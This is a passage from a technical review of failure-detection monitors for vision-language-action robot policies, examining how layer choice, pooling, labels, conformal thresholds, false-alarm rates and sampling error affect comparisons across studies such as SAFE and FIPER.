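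*SAFE* cuts each task's rollouts to the length of the shortest, so the clock has the same final value in all of them and its AUROC within the task is 0.5. Pooled over tasks, the clock's AUROC was still 0.59, because tasks differ both in where the cut falls and in how often the policy fails. The cut therefore fully controls for elapsed time only when rollouts are compared within a task.

But the cut also removes everything after the time of the fastest success from the test. In four of five tasks released with FIPER, another failure detector, it would leave only 16–24% of the time limit. If the robot usually drops the cup near the end, a layer that represents dropped cups well would score no better for it.

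Another option is to compare only the rollouts still running at a fixed step, such as half the time limit. The clock again scores 0.5, and more of each failure remains. However, the quick successes have dropped out, so the comparison now tests whether the monitor can tell failures from slow successes. The cutoff can also change which monitor scores best. On a FIPER sorting task, Li and colleagues ranked five detectors and a clock by balanced accuracy, first on full rollouts and then at a quarter of the time limit. The order reversed in 14 of the 15 pairs, though with wide uncertainty. Results for layers could be just as sensitive, so it seems wise to report more than one cutoff.

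An operator can still reasonably stop a robot that has taken twice as long as usual, but this requires only a timer. A comparison of layers should measure how much the features improve failure detection over elapsed time alone.

### False alarms per step and per rollout

If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful rollout of 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Lowering that to 5% would require a per-step rate of about 0.05%, or one step in 2,000.

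Steps in a real rollout aren't independent, since consecutive camera frames look nearly the same. False alarms therefore tend to come in runs, and the rate per rollout is lower than the formula gives. How much lower may depend on the layer. Suppose 100 successful rollouts have 100 steps each, and layers 8 and 24 both raise false alarms on 1% of steps. If layer 8's alarms fall in ten rollouts, ten steps in each, while layer 24 raises one alarm in every rollout, their false-alarm rates per rollout are 10% and 100%. Features that change sharply between steps, such as those of an action expert that draws fresh noise each time, are probably more prone to scattered alarms.

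In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, the probe that warned least had a warning active on only 2.63% of steps when the images were unaltered, but it still averaged 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. The threshold was the 95th percentile of individual step scores. Unlike a conformal threshold set on each rollout's maximum score, this does not limit the number of warnings per rollout.

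The rate per rollout also matters more to the operator. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used simulated rollouts of two VLAs to work out when alarms are worth acting on. It assumes that each alarm makes the robot stop, reset and try again. Stopping a failure early saves only the rest of that attempt, while a false alarm adds a reset and a whole new attempt. When the policy rarely fails, acting on alarms is worthwhile only if false alarms occur in at most 2.0–3.3% of successful rollouts, even with a detector that catches every failure immediately. An operator could tolerate more false alarms if the response were less disruptive, such as a short pause.

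Comparisons of monitors often use target false-alarm rates much higher than 3%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, for instance, averages its results over targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. The layer that detects the most failures at 20% may not be the best at 3%. But lower targets require more data, and a conformal threshold for a 3% target requires at least 33 successful calibration rollouts. With exactly 33, the threshold is the highest score among them.

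### Sampling error

Suppose a test has 75 failures and 75 successes, and a monitor is right about 85% of each. The standard error of its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{75} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{75}} \approx 0.029,$$

or about 3 points. A 95% interval runs almost 6 points in either direction. If layers 10 and 20 each get their own set of 150 rollouts, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4 points, so a real gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed or change sign.

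Extra successes don't make up for having fewer failures. The standard error rises from 3 points to 4 with 22 failures and 128 successes, which is roughly the split that π0's success rate gives for three unseen tasks.

Scoring the same rollouts at every layer helps a lot, because most rollouts are easy or hard for both layers and cancel out. Here is an invented example with 150 rollouts:

| | Layer 20 right | Layer 20 wrong |
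|---|---|---|
| **Layer 10 right** | 123 | 2 |
| **Layer 10 wrong** | 10 | 15 |

The detector is right on 125 of 150 rollouts (83.3%) with layer 10 and on 133 (88.7%) with layer 20. If each layer had been tested on its own set of rollouts, this 5.3-point gap would be only 1.3 standard errors and could well be chance. When both are tested on the same rollouts, only the 12 on which they disagree matter, and layer 20 gives the right answer on 10 of those. If the layers were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen only 4% of the time.

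A test with 150 rollouts of 300 steps each has 45,000 scores but only 150 outcomes, so a confidence interval that treats the steps as independent will be far too narrow.

The choice of unseen tasks adds another source of error. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports a balanced accuracy for OpenVLA of 85.2% on seen tasks and 83.4% on unseen ones, with standard deviations of 5.1 and 3.6 points over three random seeds. In *SAFE*, which also redraws the unseen tasks for each seed, one probe's AUROC on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of almost 12 points with π0. A study should therefore use the same splits for every layer, so that a difficult draw of tasks affects them all. There are only 120 ways to pick three unseen tasks out of ten, and the small probes in *SAFE* usually train in under a minute, so a study could run all 120 splits. That would remove the error from picking splits at random,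 but the results would still describe only those ten tasks.

Tests on physical robots are usually much smaller than tests in simulation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for a monitor on a real robot running π0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The training data for each of its robot monitors included at most 14 failures, and retraining on a different random draw of attempts changed the AUROC by about 0.1. A test of that size would detect few differences between layers.

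### Picking the best of 32 layers

The highest of many noisy results usually overestimates the true value. If all 32 layers of OpenVLA had a true balanced accuracy of 85%, measured with independent standard errors of 3 points, the highest measured accuracy would average about 91%. Errors at different layers of one network are correlated, so the real overestimate is smaller, but it isn't zero.

Selection can also break the conformal guarantee. In the earlier example with 50 calibration rollouts, the chance of a false alarm was 5 in 51, or 9.8%, averaged over possible calibration sets. Some sets happen to contain rollouts with low scores, which makes the threshold too low and the true false-alarm rate higher. Across calibration sets, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

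Suppose the engineer computes such a threshold for all 32 layers and keeps the layer that detects the most failures. If the layers are equally good and their scores have the same distribution, the chosen layer will tend to be the one whose threshold came out lowest by chance. With independent layers and many test failures, its true false-alarm rate would average about 20%, twice the target. Correlation between layers reduces this excess too.

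*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes how choosing the most attractive result from several valid conformal methods can void the guarantee. When the layer is chosen this way, the calibration rollouts have influenced the choice and the new rollout hasn't, so the new rollout's maximum is no longer equally likely to take any of the 51 places. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) restores the symmetry by including the new case in the selection, but that would be awkward for a monitor because the new rollout is still under way.

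A separate selection set is simpler. An engineer with 100 successful rollouts can use 50 of them, along with some failures, to choose the layer, and the other 50 to set the threshold for that layer alone. Because the second 50 were not used to choose the layer, the chance of a false alarm is again 5 in 51. Alternatively, the engineer could set all 32 thresholds strictly enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at one or more layers below 10%. The target for each layer would then be about 0.3%, which requires at least 319 successful rollouts.

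The settings of published monitors aren't always chosen on separate rollouts from those used to set the threshold or test the monitor. *SAFE* chooses its pooling method on the same held-out rollouts whose successes later set the threshold. It compares only a few pooling methods, so the effect may be small, but small choices can matter. FIPER's published settings were the ones that did best on the test rollouts. When Li and colleagues instead chose the settings on one half of those rollouts and tested on the other, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for early detection, fell by 4 points on average and by 15 on a task with only 20 test rollouts.

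### A protocol for comparing layers

A comparison that avoids these errors could go as follows.

1. Record every feature source during the same rollouts. For OpenVLA, one vector per block and step, stored at 16-bit precision, comes to less than 70 GB for 500 rollouts of up to 520 steps. The logger in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* saved only one layer at a time, so each layer needed its own rollouts.

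2. Use the same kind of score and the same pooling for every source. Within the backbone, that means reading the same token positions at each layer. The visual encoder has no action tokens, so a comparison with it should average the image patches in both places. Any constant added to the variances should be in proportion to the layer's own scale.

3. Hold out some tasks completely. Divide the rollouts of the remaining tasks into separate sets for training, choosing settings, calibration and testing, and keep all rollouts from one starting position in the same set. Otherwise a probe may do well by recognizing the starting position.

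4. Cut the rollouts of each task to the same length and compute the AUROC within tasks. Run a clock and a task-only score through the same evaluation, to check that neither gets credit.

5. Compare detection rates at the same measured false-alarm rate per rollout. Equal targets aren't enough, because thresholds set for 10% on 50 successes can easily give one layer a true rate of 6% and another 14%. Compute the interval for the difference between layers by resampling whole rollouts, or whole tasks if there are enough of them.

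6. Add rollouts with benign changes, such as new lighting or a different tablecloth, and count how many of the successful ones raise an alarm at the threshold set without those changes. Include some kinds of change in the monitor's training data and keep others out, since a layer may ignore only the kinds it has met before.

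## Layer-by-layer comparisons inside one policy

Most VLA monitors use a layer that their designers picked in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses only the hidden state just before the policy's final layer. Fewer papers compare layers directly. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* trains the same detector separately on each of OpenVLA's 32 backbone layers, and *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* compares three layers on partly blocked camera images. Rogers and colleagues test only the first layer, where a monitor should struggle if useful features appear only in later layers.

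### All 32 layers of OpenVLA

The detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* averages the vectors of the seven action tokens that OpenVLA produces for each action, then averages the results over windows of four steps. An LSTM with 256 hidden units turns the sequence of window averages into a failure score between 0 and 1.

The training labels give only the outcome of each rollout, although a failed rollout usually starts with many steps of normal movement. Two losses deal with this. The first takes one failed and one successful rollout and compares their highest scores:

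$$\mathcal L_{\text{inter}} = \max\!\left(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{succ}}\right).$$

With the margin $m_r$ at 1, the loss reaches zero only when the failed rollout's score peaks at 1 and the successful rollout's score stays at 0. The second loss applies within a single failed rollout. It treats the window where the score rises most sharply as the onset of failure, and requires the average score from that window onward to exceed the average before it by at least 0.2.

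Suppose a failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. The first loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training pushes the two peaks further apart. The failed rollout's scores rise most sharply at the fourth window. They average 0.13 before that window and 0.75 from it onward, which already satisfies the second loss. On OpenVLA, the first loss alone gives 82.5% balanced accuracy, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, and adding the second raises that to 84.3%.

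In the sweep, layers 20 to 31 were generally more accurate and steadier than the early layers, but no single layer stood out, and the good layers differed by only about 3 points of balanced accuracy. The default average of all 32 layers matched or beat the best single layer, with 85.2% on seen tasks and 83.4% on unseen ones. The paper plots the early layers' results but does not state in the text how much worse they were.

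A 3-point spread is too small to justify preferring layer 27 to layer 22. Each run tested only 105 rollouts of seen tasks, so sampling error could account for most of the spread, even in an average of three runs.

The good result for the average is weaker evidence about early layers than it seems. In many transformers, every block adds something to the vectors, so they get longer with depth and a plain average consists mostly of late layers. The developers also tuned the detector's learning rate, regularization and size on OpenVLA, probably with the average as input, and a single layer might do better with its own settings.

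It isn't surprising that early layers work to some extent, because OpenVLA feeds each finished number of an action back in as a token before it generates the next. Even at the first layer, the action tokens therefore identify most of the movement the robot is about to make. That can be enough to reveal a stuck robot. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) inspected failed rollouts and found that OpenVLA often stagnates, with the gripper settling into a nearly fixed pose and the commanded movements shrinking to almost nothing. A detector on an early layer could recognize this from the action tokens without learning anything about the scene.

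The sweep can't show whether late layers react less to harmless changes, because balanced accuracy combines missed failures and false alarms. A layer that detects 95% of failures with 25% false alarms has a balanced accuracy of 85%, and so does one that detects 80% with 10% false alarms. An alarm at any step counts as a detection, so if failed rollouts kept their full length in the test, the extra time would give every layer more chances to detect the failure and make the layers look more alike than they are.

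Small differences are also to be expected here because the detector is an LSTM. The argument about usable information predicts that depth matters less for flexible detectors like this one than for simple ones. Repeating the layer sweep with a linear probe or plain distances would be a harder test of the claim that later layers make failure easier to read. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* includes distance scores, but only on the averaged features. Mahalanobis distance reached 67.0% on seen tasks and 51.3% on unseen ones, while cosine nearest-neighbour distance reached 75.8% and 63.9%. Both scores used failed as well as successful rollouts for comparison. It is unknown whether a better layer would have improved them.

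### The first layer, averaged over the image

Rogers and colleagues take features from layer 0 of OpenVLA and average them over the image tokens instead of the action tokens. They give no reason for choosing this layer and test no others.

Layer 0 is at the start of the backbone, but the image has already passed through two complete image networks, which OpenVLA's training had adapted to robot control, and through the projector. Testing layer 0 is therefore close to testing the policy's visual encoder. The image tokens also come before the instruction in OpenVLA's input, and attention is causal, so their vectors can't contain information from the instruction at any layer.

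At each time step, the monitor averages these vectors over the latest 40 steps and passes the result to that step's own logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability of failure. Training used 324 rollouts from ten tasks, and the test set had 51 failures and 44 successes from the same tasks.

The AUROC was 0.80 over all test frames, 0.68 in the first 80 steps, and 0.75 between steps 240 and 319. Much of the 0.80 could come from elapsed time. If every success ended at step 260 and every failure ran to step 520, half of all failure frames would come later than any success frame, and a score that only counted steps would get an AUROC of 0.75. Fitting a separate regression for each step makes it easy to exploit elapsed time, because the regressions for late steps can output a high failure probability whatever the features are.

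The probe may have reached its early AUROC of 0.68 just by recognizing the task. Predicting failure from OpenVLA's failure rate on each task, without any features, would give a slightly higher AUROC of 0.70.

### Warnings before the point of no return

The most informative test in this study measures whether the monitor can predict failure while the robot can still succeed. Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states from the failed rollouts and ran OpenVLA four times from each, with some randomness in its choice of actions. They define the point of no return as the earliest tested moment from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. With four runs per state, this means that no run succeeded from that moment or any later tested one.

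This is a rough estimate, as they acknowledge. A state with a true success rate of 30% would still produce four failures about a quarter of the time. Each continuation also gets only the time left in the original rollout, so those that start late can fail by running out of time. They therefore excluded failures whose point of no return came after step 420.

They then compared the remaining 25 failures, up to the last moment each was still recoverable, with successes at the same time steps, to remove the advantage of counting steps. The AUROC fell to 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.74. So the first layer seems to contain a little warning of failure, though part of that may still be information about the task.

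They also tried replacing the raw vectors with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector using at most 64 of 2,048 learned features. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning.

| Test | Raw vectors | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all test frames | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| AUROC before the point of no return | 0.65 (0.57–0.74) | 0.71 (0.62–0.79) |

The gain from the sparse features may not be real, because the intervals overlap so much. The autoencoder was also trained on all 500 rollouts, including the test ones, though without their outcomes. If the gain is real, it would mean that the sparse features make the same information easier for a linear probe to use, much as a later layer might.

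Individual features show what the first layer responds to. The 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active came from four tasks, and 29 of them failed. The feature was high when the robot stood nearly still next to the object it should have been moving. This is a plausible sign of failure, and the 40-step average probably helps expose it. Three other features also had 29 failures in their top 30 rollouts, but those rollouts all came from one task, the one with two moka pots. OpenVLA fails 44 of its 50 attempts at that task, so 30 attempts chosen at random would include about 26 failures. These three features may just indicate that moka pots are present.

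As an alarm, the monitor on the sparse features had these results:

| Alarm when failure probability reaches | False-alarm rate | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

The alarm sounds after two consecutive evaluations above the threshold. Even at the strictest setting, it interrupts 6 of the 44 successful rollouts and gives timely warning of only a third of the failures. If the robot has to stop and start over after each alarm, its operator would need far fewer false alarms.

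### A late layer on unseen tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) introduces a probe called VLA-TuG and tests it on two policies. The probe reads the last backbone layer (the 18th) of π0.5, after normalization, and layer 16 of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. At each policy call, it averages the tokens of the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM processes the sequence of these vectors.

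An earlier backbone layer can be closer to the action than the last one. When π0.5 generates a movement, the action expert's last layer attends to keys and values that the backbone computes from the output of layer 17, and nothing in the policy uses the final output of layer 18. Fine-tuning on movements alone would therefore not directly optimize that final output.

Podolinsky and colleagues used a Gemini model to mark when each failure became apparent in the videos. A detection counts only if the alarm comes by then. Their main measure is the average early-detection rate across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so a score unrelated to failure would get about 20%. The table gives this measure, in percent, for tasks the monitors were not trained on. All three monitors take the same vectors as input.

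| Unseen test | Policy | Probe of Podolinsky and colleagues | LSTM probe from *SAFE* | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, new tasks | π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-10, new tasks | GR00T N1.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | GR00T N1.7 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 30.6 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | GR00T N1.7 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 22.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | GR00T N1.7 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 15.9 |
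| Real arm, new task | GR00T N1.7 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 19.6 |

The experiments used 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a larger benchmark. In half of the LIBERO-10 rollouts, objects partly blocked the main camera's view, because the policies rarely failed without these obstructions.

The new probe beat all the baselines in four of the six settings, but some of these leads are uncertain. For π0.5, its result had a standard deviation of 21 points across splits. On the real arm, it led by less than a point, and each run had only 12 to 14 successful rollouts for calibration.

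On seen tasks, Mahalanobis distance did better than the new probe with π0.5 (85.7 against 75.1) and slightly better in the runs that held out a skill (71.2 against 67.8). On the held-out skills, it did worse than chance. If a monitor relies on closeness to stored examples, late-layer vectors can therefore separate failures from successes very well on familiar tasks and still mislead on new ones.

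### Certifying both error rates

Podolinsky and colleagues use a method called Learn-then-Test to guarantee both early detection and few false alarms, with a target for each. The method tests candidate thresholds on labelled calibration rollouts and accepts one only if a monitor that missed either target would be very unlikely to produce the observed results. If no threshold passes, the method sets none.

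The test is strict enough that, with 80 successful calibration rollouts and a false-alarm target of 20%, a threshold passes only if at most 6 rollouts trigger an alarm. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have 6 or fewer alarms about 0.2% of the time, which is just below the method's cutoff of 0.25%. The method gets this cutoff by dividing a total error allowance of 10% equally among 40 starting points.

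On LIBERO-X, the method could certify at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection in 7 of 14 runs. Both targets held on seen tasks in all seven. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, the false-alarm target held in five runs and the detection target in four. False alarms on unseen tasks averaged 15.5%, and early detection averaged 37.0%. With a limit of 10% false alarms, no detection target passed in even half of the runs.

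Most of the certified threshold's robustness seems to come from its being stricter, and a designer can set a stricter threshold with features from any layer. On unseen tasks, an ordinary conformal threshold with the same 20% target gave 37.2% false alarms, but one with a 10% target gave 15.6% false alarms and 35.3% early detection, almost the same as the certified threshold. The comparison is loose because the averages for the ordinary thresholds cover all 14 runs, while those for the certified threshold cover only seven.

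Podolinsky and colleagues didn't compare layers, which they list as a limitation. They also didn't test the probe without one of the cameras or without the instruction, so their results don't show whether the wrist camera or the instruction contributes anything. This test should be easy to add, since each vector keeps the three averages in separate thirds and they have released the vectors from the simulated rollouts. In π0.5, the text prompt also includes the joint state, so an apparent contribution from the instruction could come from the arm's position.

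### Depth compared with labels, detector and tasks

Setting the three studies side by side can't show which depth is best, because almost everything else differs too.

| | *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* | Rogers and colleagues | Podolinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | OpenVLA 0 to 31, and their average | OpenVLA 0 | π0.5 layer 18; GR00T N1.7 layer 16 |
| Tokens | Action tokens | Image tokens | Each camera and the instruction, separately |
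| Detector | LSTM | Logistic regression for each step | LSTM |
| Labels | Outcome of the rollout | Outcome of the rollout | Outcome and time of failure |
| Test tasks | Seen and unseen | Seen | Seen and unseen |
| Measure | Balanced accuracy | AUROC over frames | Early detection at up to 40% false alarms |

The first two studies overlap at layer 0 of the same policy, but one monitor uses tokens for the coming action and the other uses tokens from the camera image. An AUROC of 0.80 from image tokens therefore doesn't contradict a sweep in which early action-token layers did worse. It also doesn't show that depth is irrelevant, since the same logistic regression might have scored higher on a later layer.

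Results from changing the detector while keeping the features fixed help show how large the effect of layer choice is. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports several such detector changes for OpenVLA. The figures here are averages over seen and unseen tasks.

| Change | Balanced accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| One good layer to another | – | Up to about 3 points |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 to a conformal one | 82.6% to 84.3% | 2 points |
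| MLP to LSTM | 76.5% to 84.3% | 8 points |
| Cosine nearest-neighbour distance to trained LSTM | 69.9% to 84.3% | 14 points |
| Failure label on every step to the two losses above | 64.9% to 84.3% | 19 points |

The last difference probably overstates the importance of labels. The MLP probe from *SAFE* also labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, but gives later steps more weight, and it reached 79.9% on the same features. That leaves a gap of about 4 points. The choice of detector still matters more than the choice among OpenVLA's later layers. It can't be compared with the choice between an early layer and a late one, because no published result measures that difference.

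The choice of labels had a larger effect in tests by Podolinsky and colleagues. They label every step of a failed rollout up to the annotated failure as positive and ignore later steps, which they argue teach a probe what a robot looks like once it has already failed. When they labelled the whole failed rollout as positive instead, the result on new LIBERO-X skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6, close to the level of a random score. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, the change made no clear difference. Their measure favours labels that stop at the failure because it rewards only early alarms, but early alarms are also what an operator would want.

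The mix of training tasks may matter as much. Ma and colleagues trained the MLP probe from *SAFE* on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other seven. With OpenVLA, its AUROC on those seven was 0.545, barely above chance. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the same kind of probe was trained on seven tasks and had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on the other three. The two studies also differ in the number of training rollouts (90 and 210), in the measure they report, and possibly in the layer, since Ma and colleagues don't name the one they used.

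Better labels didn't reliably make up for having few tasks. Ma and colleagues pretrained their own MLP detector on signs of trouble in the actions, such as abrupt changes between consecutive predictions, then fine-tuned it on a few rollouts in which people had marked when things went wrong. This raised the AUROC for unseen tasks from 0.677 to 0.818 with π0 but lowered it from 0.545 to 0.503 with OpenVLA. A designer with OpenVLA rollouts from only three tasks would probably gain more from recording further tasks than from searching through the model's later layers.

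## Studies of last-layer and action-head features

Failure detection also depends on decisions other than the choice of layer, as two studies show. *SAFE* and Seligmann and colleagues both use the last vectors a policy computes before converting them into action tokens or, in a flow-matching policy, into the velocity that corrects the noisy actions. *SAFE* trains a probe on successful and failed rollouts from several tasks. Seligmann and colleagues use no failures and measure how far the vectors are from those computed on the policy's training data.

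### Pooling options in SAFE

OpenVLA generates seven tokens for each action, so its last layer produces seven vectors per step. π0 produces many more because it computes a vector for every action in the chunk at every correction step. With 50 actions and ten correction steps, that makes 500 vectors. *SAFE* reduces the action and correction dimensions separately. For instance, it could take only the first action in the chunk and concatenate its vectors from the first and last correction steps.

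These options keep different information. The vectors at the first correction reflect the observation and pure noise, while those at the last reflect an almost finished movement. The robot is about to execute the first action in the chunk, but it often replans before reaching the last. Averaging over the chunk should cancel some of the noise, since the program draws separate noise for each action. Averaging over the corrections should cancel much less, because they all start from the same draw.

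For π0-FAST there is one more choice, between the vectors before and after the policy's final normalization. This operation divides a vector by the root mean square of its numbers, then multiplies each feature by a learned weight $g_i$:

$$\hat x_i = g_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}.$$

Normalization makes the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) identical because they differ only in length. If failure made the vectors longer without changing their direction, a monitor that used them after normalization would miss it. Cosine distance ignores length, so whether the monitor uses vectors from before or after normalization should matter more for Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance.

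*SAFE* picks the best option separately for each score. The probes had three options with OpenVLA, six with π0-FAST, and nine with π0 on LIBERO-10. The paper lists the selected options but doesn't report how each option scored, so pooling may have changed the AUROC by one point or by ten. The real-robot experiments involved no search, and every method used the average of the normalized vectors. The *SAFE* project has released its code and real-robot rollouts, so comparing the options should be fairly easy.

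Averaging can destroy information that a policy needs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) passed policies' internal vectors through sparse autoencoders while the policies ran. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of rollouts with an autoencoder that handled each token separately, but in only 3% with one built for averaged tokens. Success for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA, fell from 80% to 7%. A monitor may tolerate averaging much better, because it only has to produce one score, while a policy has to produce a different movement for each position in the chunk.

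### Probes and distances on the same layer

The table gives AUROC in percent. SimplerEnv is a simulator that imitates two real robot setups, and *SAFE* tested an independent reproduction of π0 on it.

| Test | MLP probe | LSTM probe | Cosine nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four simulated tests, seen tasks | 81.4 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| Average of four simulated tests, unseen tasks | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.9 | 67.5 |
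| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10, unseen | 73.5 | 72.5 | 69.5 | 58.9 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10, unseen | 80.4 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| π0, LIBERO-10, unseen | 73.3 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv, unseen | 84.8 | 80.1 | 71.3 | 52.8 |
| π0-FAST, real arm, seen | 86.8 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 75.5 |
| π0-FAST, real arm, unseen | 64.2 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 53.9 |

On seen tasks in simulation, trained probes do barely better than distance measures. On unseen tasks, the MLP probe leads cosine distance by 4 points on average, but most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv. Over the three LIBERO-10 tests, the probe averages 75.7 and cosine distance 74.8. SimplerEnv has only four tasks for each robot, one of which is unseen, and the results vary a lot depending on which one it is. Mahalanobis distance had a standard deviation of 32 points on SimplerEnv, so it must have ranked successes above failures in at least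 one split. The evidence that probes transfer better than distances therefore depends on very few tasks.

One baseline ignores the policy's internals and measures only how much consecutive action chunks disagree where they overlap. It doesn't apply to OpenVLA, which produces one action at a time. On the other three simulated tests, its AUROC was 74.2 on seen tasks and 73.7 on unseen ones, compared with 86.0 and 75.4 for cosine distance on last-layer features. Using the last layer this way helped a lot on seen tasks but very little on unseen ones. The MLP probe had a larger advantage on unseen tasks, with an AUROC of 79.5.

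The real-arm result on seen tasks is probably the best evidence that last-layer features reflect how an attempt is going, and not only which task it is. Each of the 13 tasks has as many successes as failures, so recognizing the task doesn't help the probe. But the rollouts continue for a fixed time even after the robot has succeeded, and in two successful examples the probe's running total stopped rising once the task was complete. Some of the 86.8 score could therefore come from recognizing a finished task, which is easier than predicting a failure. On unseen tasks, the probe had only a weak signal.

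### Alarms at the first step

With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the MLP probe flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, with a nominal false-alarm target of 15%. The robot had barely moved, so the probe must have relied on the scene, the instruction and the first planned movement. It may have recognized starting layouts that the policy can't handle, or something associated with difficult tasks. Li and colleagues' task-only score reached 0.843 on the same rollouts, so task difficulty alone can explain much of this early detection.

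To judge the timing of alarms, *SAFE* also had a person watch videos of the failures and mark when they would have stepped in. The probe's alarms for π0 and π0-FAST often came before these marks. Some of the marks are at the end of the video, because the robot seemed to be doing fine until it ran out of time. *SAFE* suggests that these failures are hard for any detector, since the policy was probably on the right track.

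### The failure zone

The idea for the probe came from *SAFE*'s t-SNE plots of the last-layer vectors. This method arranges high-dimensional vectors on a page so that close neighbours stay close, without using the rollouts' outcomes. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, vectors from failed rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region, which *SAFE* calls the "failure zone". In one rollout, the vectors stayed outside this zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

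The zone may reflect one common result of failing. When π0-FAST fails on these tasks, its actions usually become unstable and the arm ends up in a strange pose, outside the camera's view. A monitor that recognized only this pose would raise its alarm late. Elapsed time may also explain part of the pattern, because the simulator stops successful rollouts early. The plots colour the points of a failed rollout from blue to red as it goes on, so the reddest points come from steps that few successful rollouts reach. The AUROC results avoid this problem because *SAFE* compares rollouts of equal length within each task.

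OpenVLA fails differently in that its robot tends to freeze or tremble partway through a task. The vectors form many small clusters instead of one zone, but the probe still reached 73.5 on unseen tasks, so it doesn't need a single visible zone.

On the real arm, the successes and failures overlapped in the plot. *SAFE* suggests that failures have less in common when the tasks range from closing a door to unfolding a cloth. This fits the drop from 86.8 to 64.2, since a probe could learn what failure looks like in each familiar task without learning much that applies to a new one. However, reducing thousands of features to two dimensions can hide a difference that a probe finds easily, so the overlap doesn't prove that the information is missing.

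### False alarms on new tasks

*SAFE* sets its threshold using successful rollouts of seen tasks and applies it to unseen tasks. False alarms stayed close to the target in two of the five tests (OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and the π0 reproduction on SimplerEnv) and exceeded it in the other three (π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, and π0-FAST on the real arm). None of the baselines met the target consistently either. All results come from one split of the tasks, so a different split might have changed which tests met the target.

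A small difference in scores between tasks can raise the false-alarm rate substantially. Suppose the highest score in each successful rollout follows a normal distribution, and the threshold gives 10% false alarms on seen tasks. If these scores are one standard deviation higher on a new task, the false-alarm rate there is 39%. The AUROC within the new task could still be perfect, because the scores of failed rollouts may have risen too.

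*SAFE* uses only the last layer, which it lists as a limitation, and leaves combining layers to future work. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* later combined them by averaging.

### Early detection and failure rates in VLA-FAIL

Seligmann and colleagues tested π0.5 and X-VLA on six tasks with a real robot arm. The tasks were stacking small blocks, putting red cubes in a drawer, nesting cups, working through a sequence in a toy kitchen, stacking two T-shaped objects, and putting the right cup in a toy mixer. They fine-tuned the policies on 100 demonstrations per task.

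Every rollout ran until the time limit, even after the robot succeeded, so a rollout's length alone doesn't show whether it succeeded. But the demonstrations had taught the robot to return to its home position and wait after finishing. A robot that succeeded quickly therefore spent most of the rollout in a familiar pose, while one still attempting the task had more chances to produce a high score.

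Many rollouts also began with layouts outside the training data, such as cups placed beyond the usual area, and most policies failed on these. The results combine these rollouts with ones that began from familiar layouts, so a score can predict failure well just by separating unusual layouts from familiar ones.

Their measure of early detection starts from the average time of the first alarm in failed rollouts, which they compute much as *SAFE* does, with 1 for a missed failure. If the alarm sounds at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in three failures and never in a fourth, the average is 0.55. They call this the penalized detection time. A low threshold improves it but causes false alarms, so they compute it at many thresholds and plot it against precision, the share of alarms that are right. The final measure is the area under this curve,

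$$\sum_k (P_k - P_{k-1})\,\mathrm{PDT}_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the precision at threshold $k$ and $\mathrm{PDT}_k$ is the penalized detection time. Lower is better. The sum begins at the precision of a monitor that always raises an alarm, which equals the failure rate.

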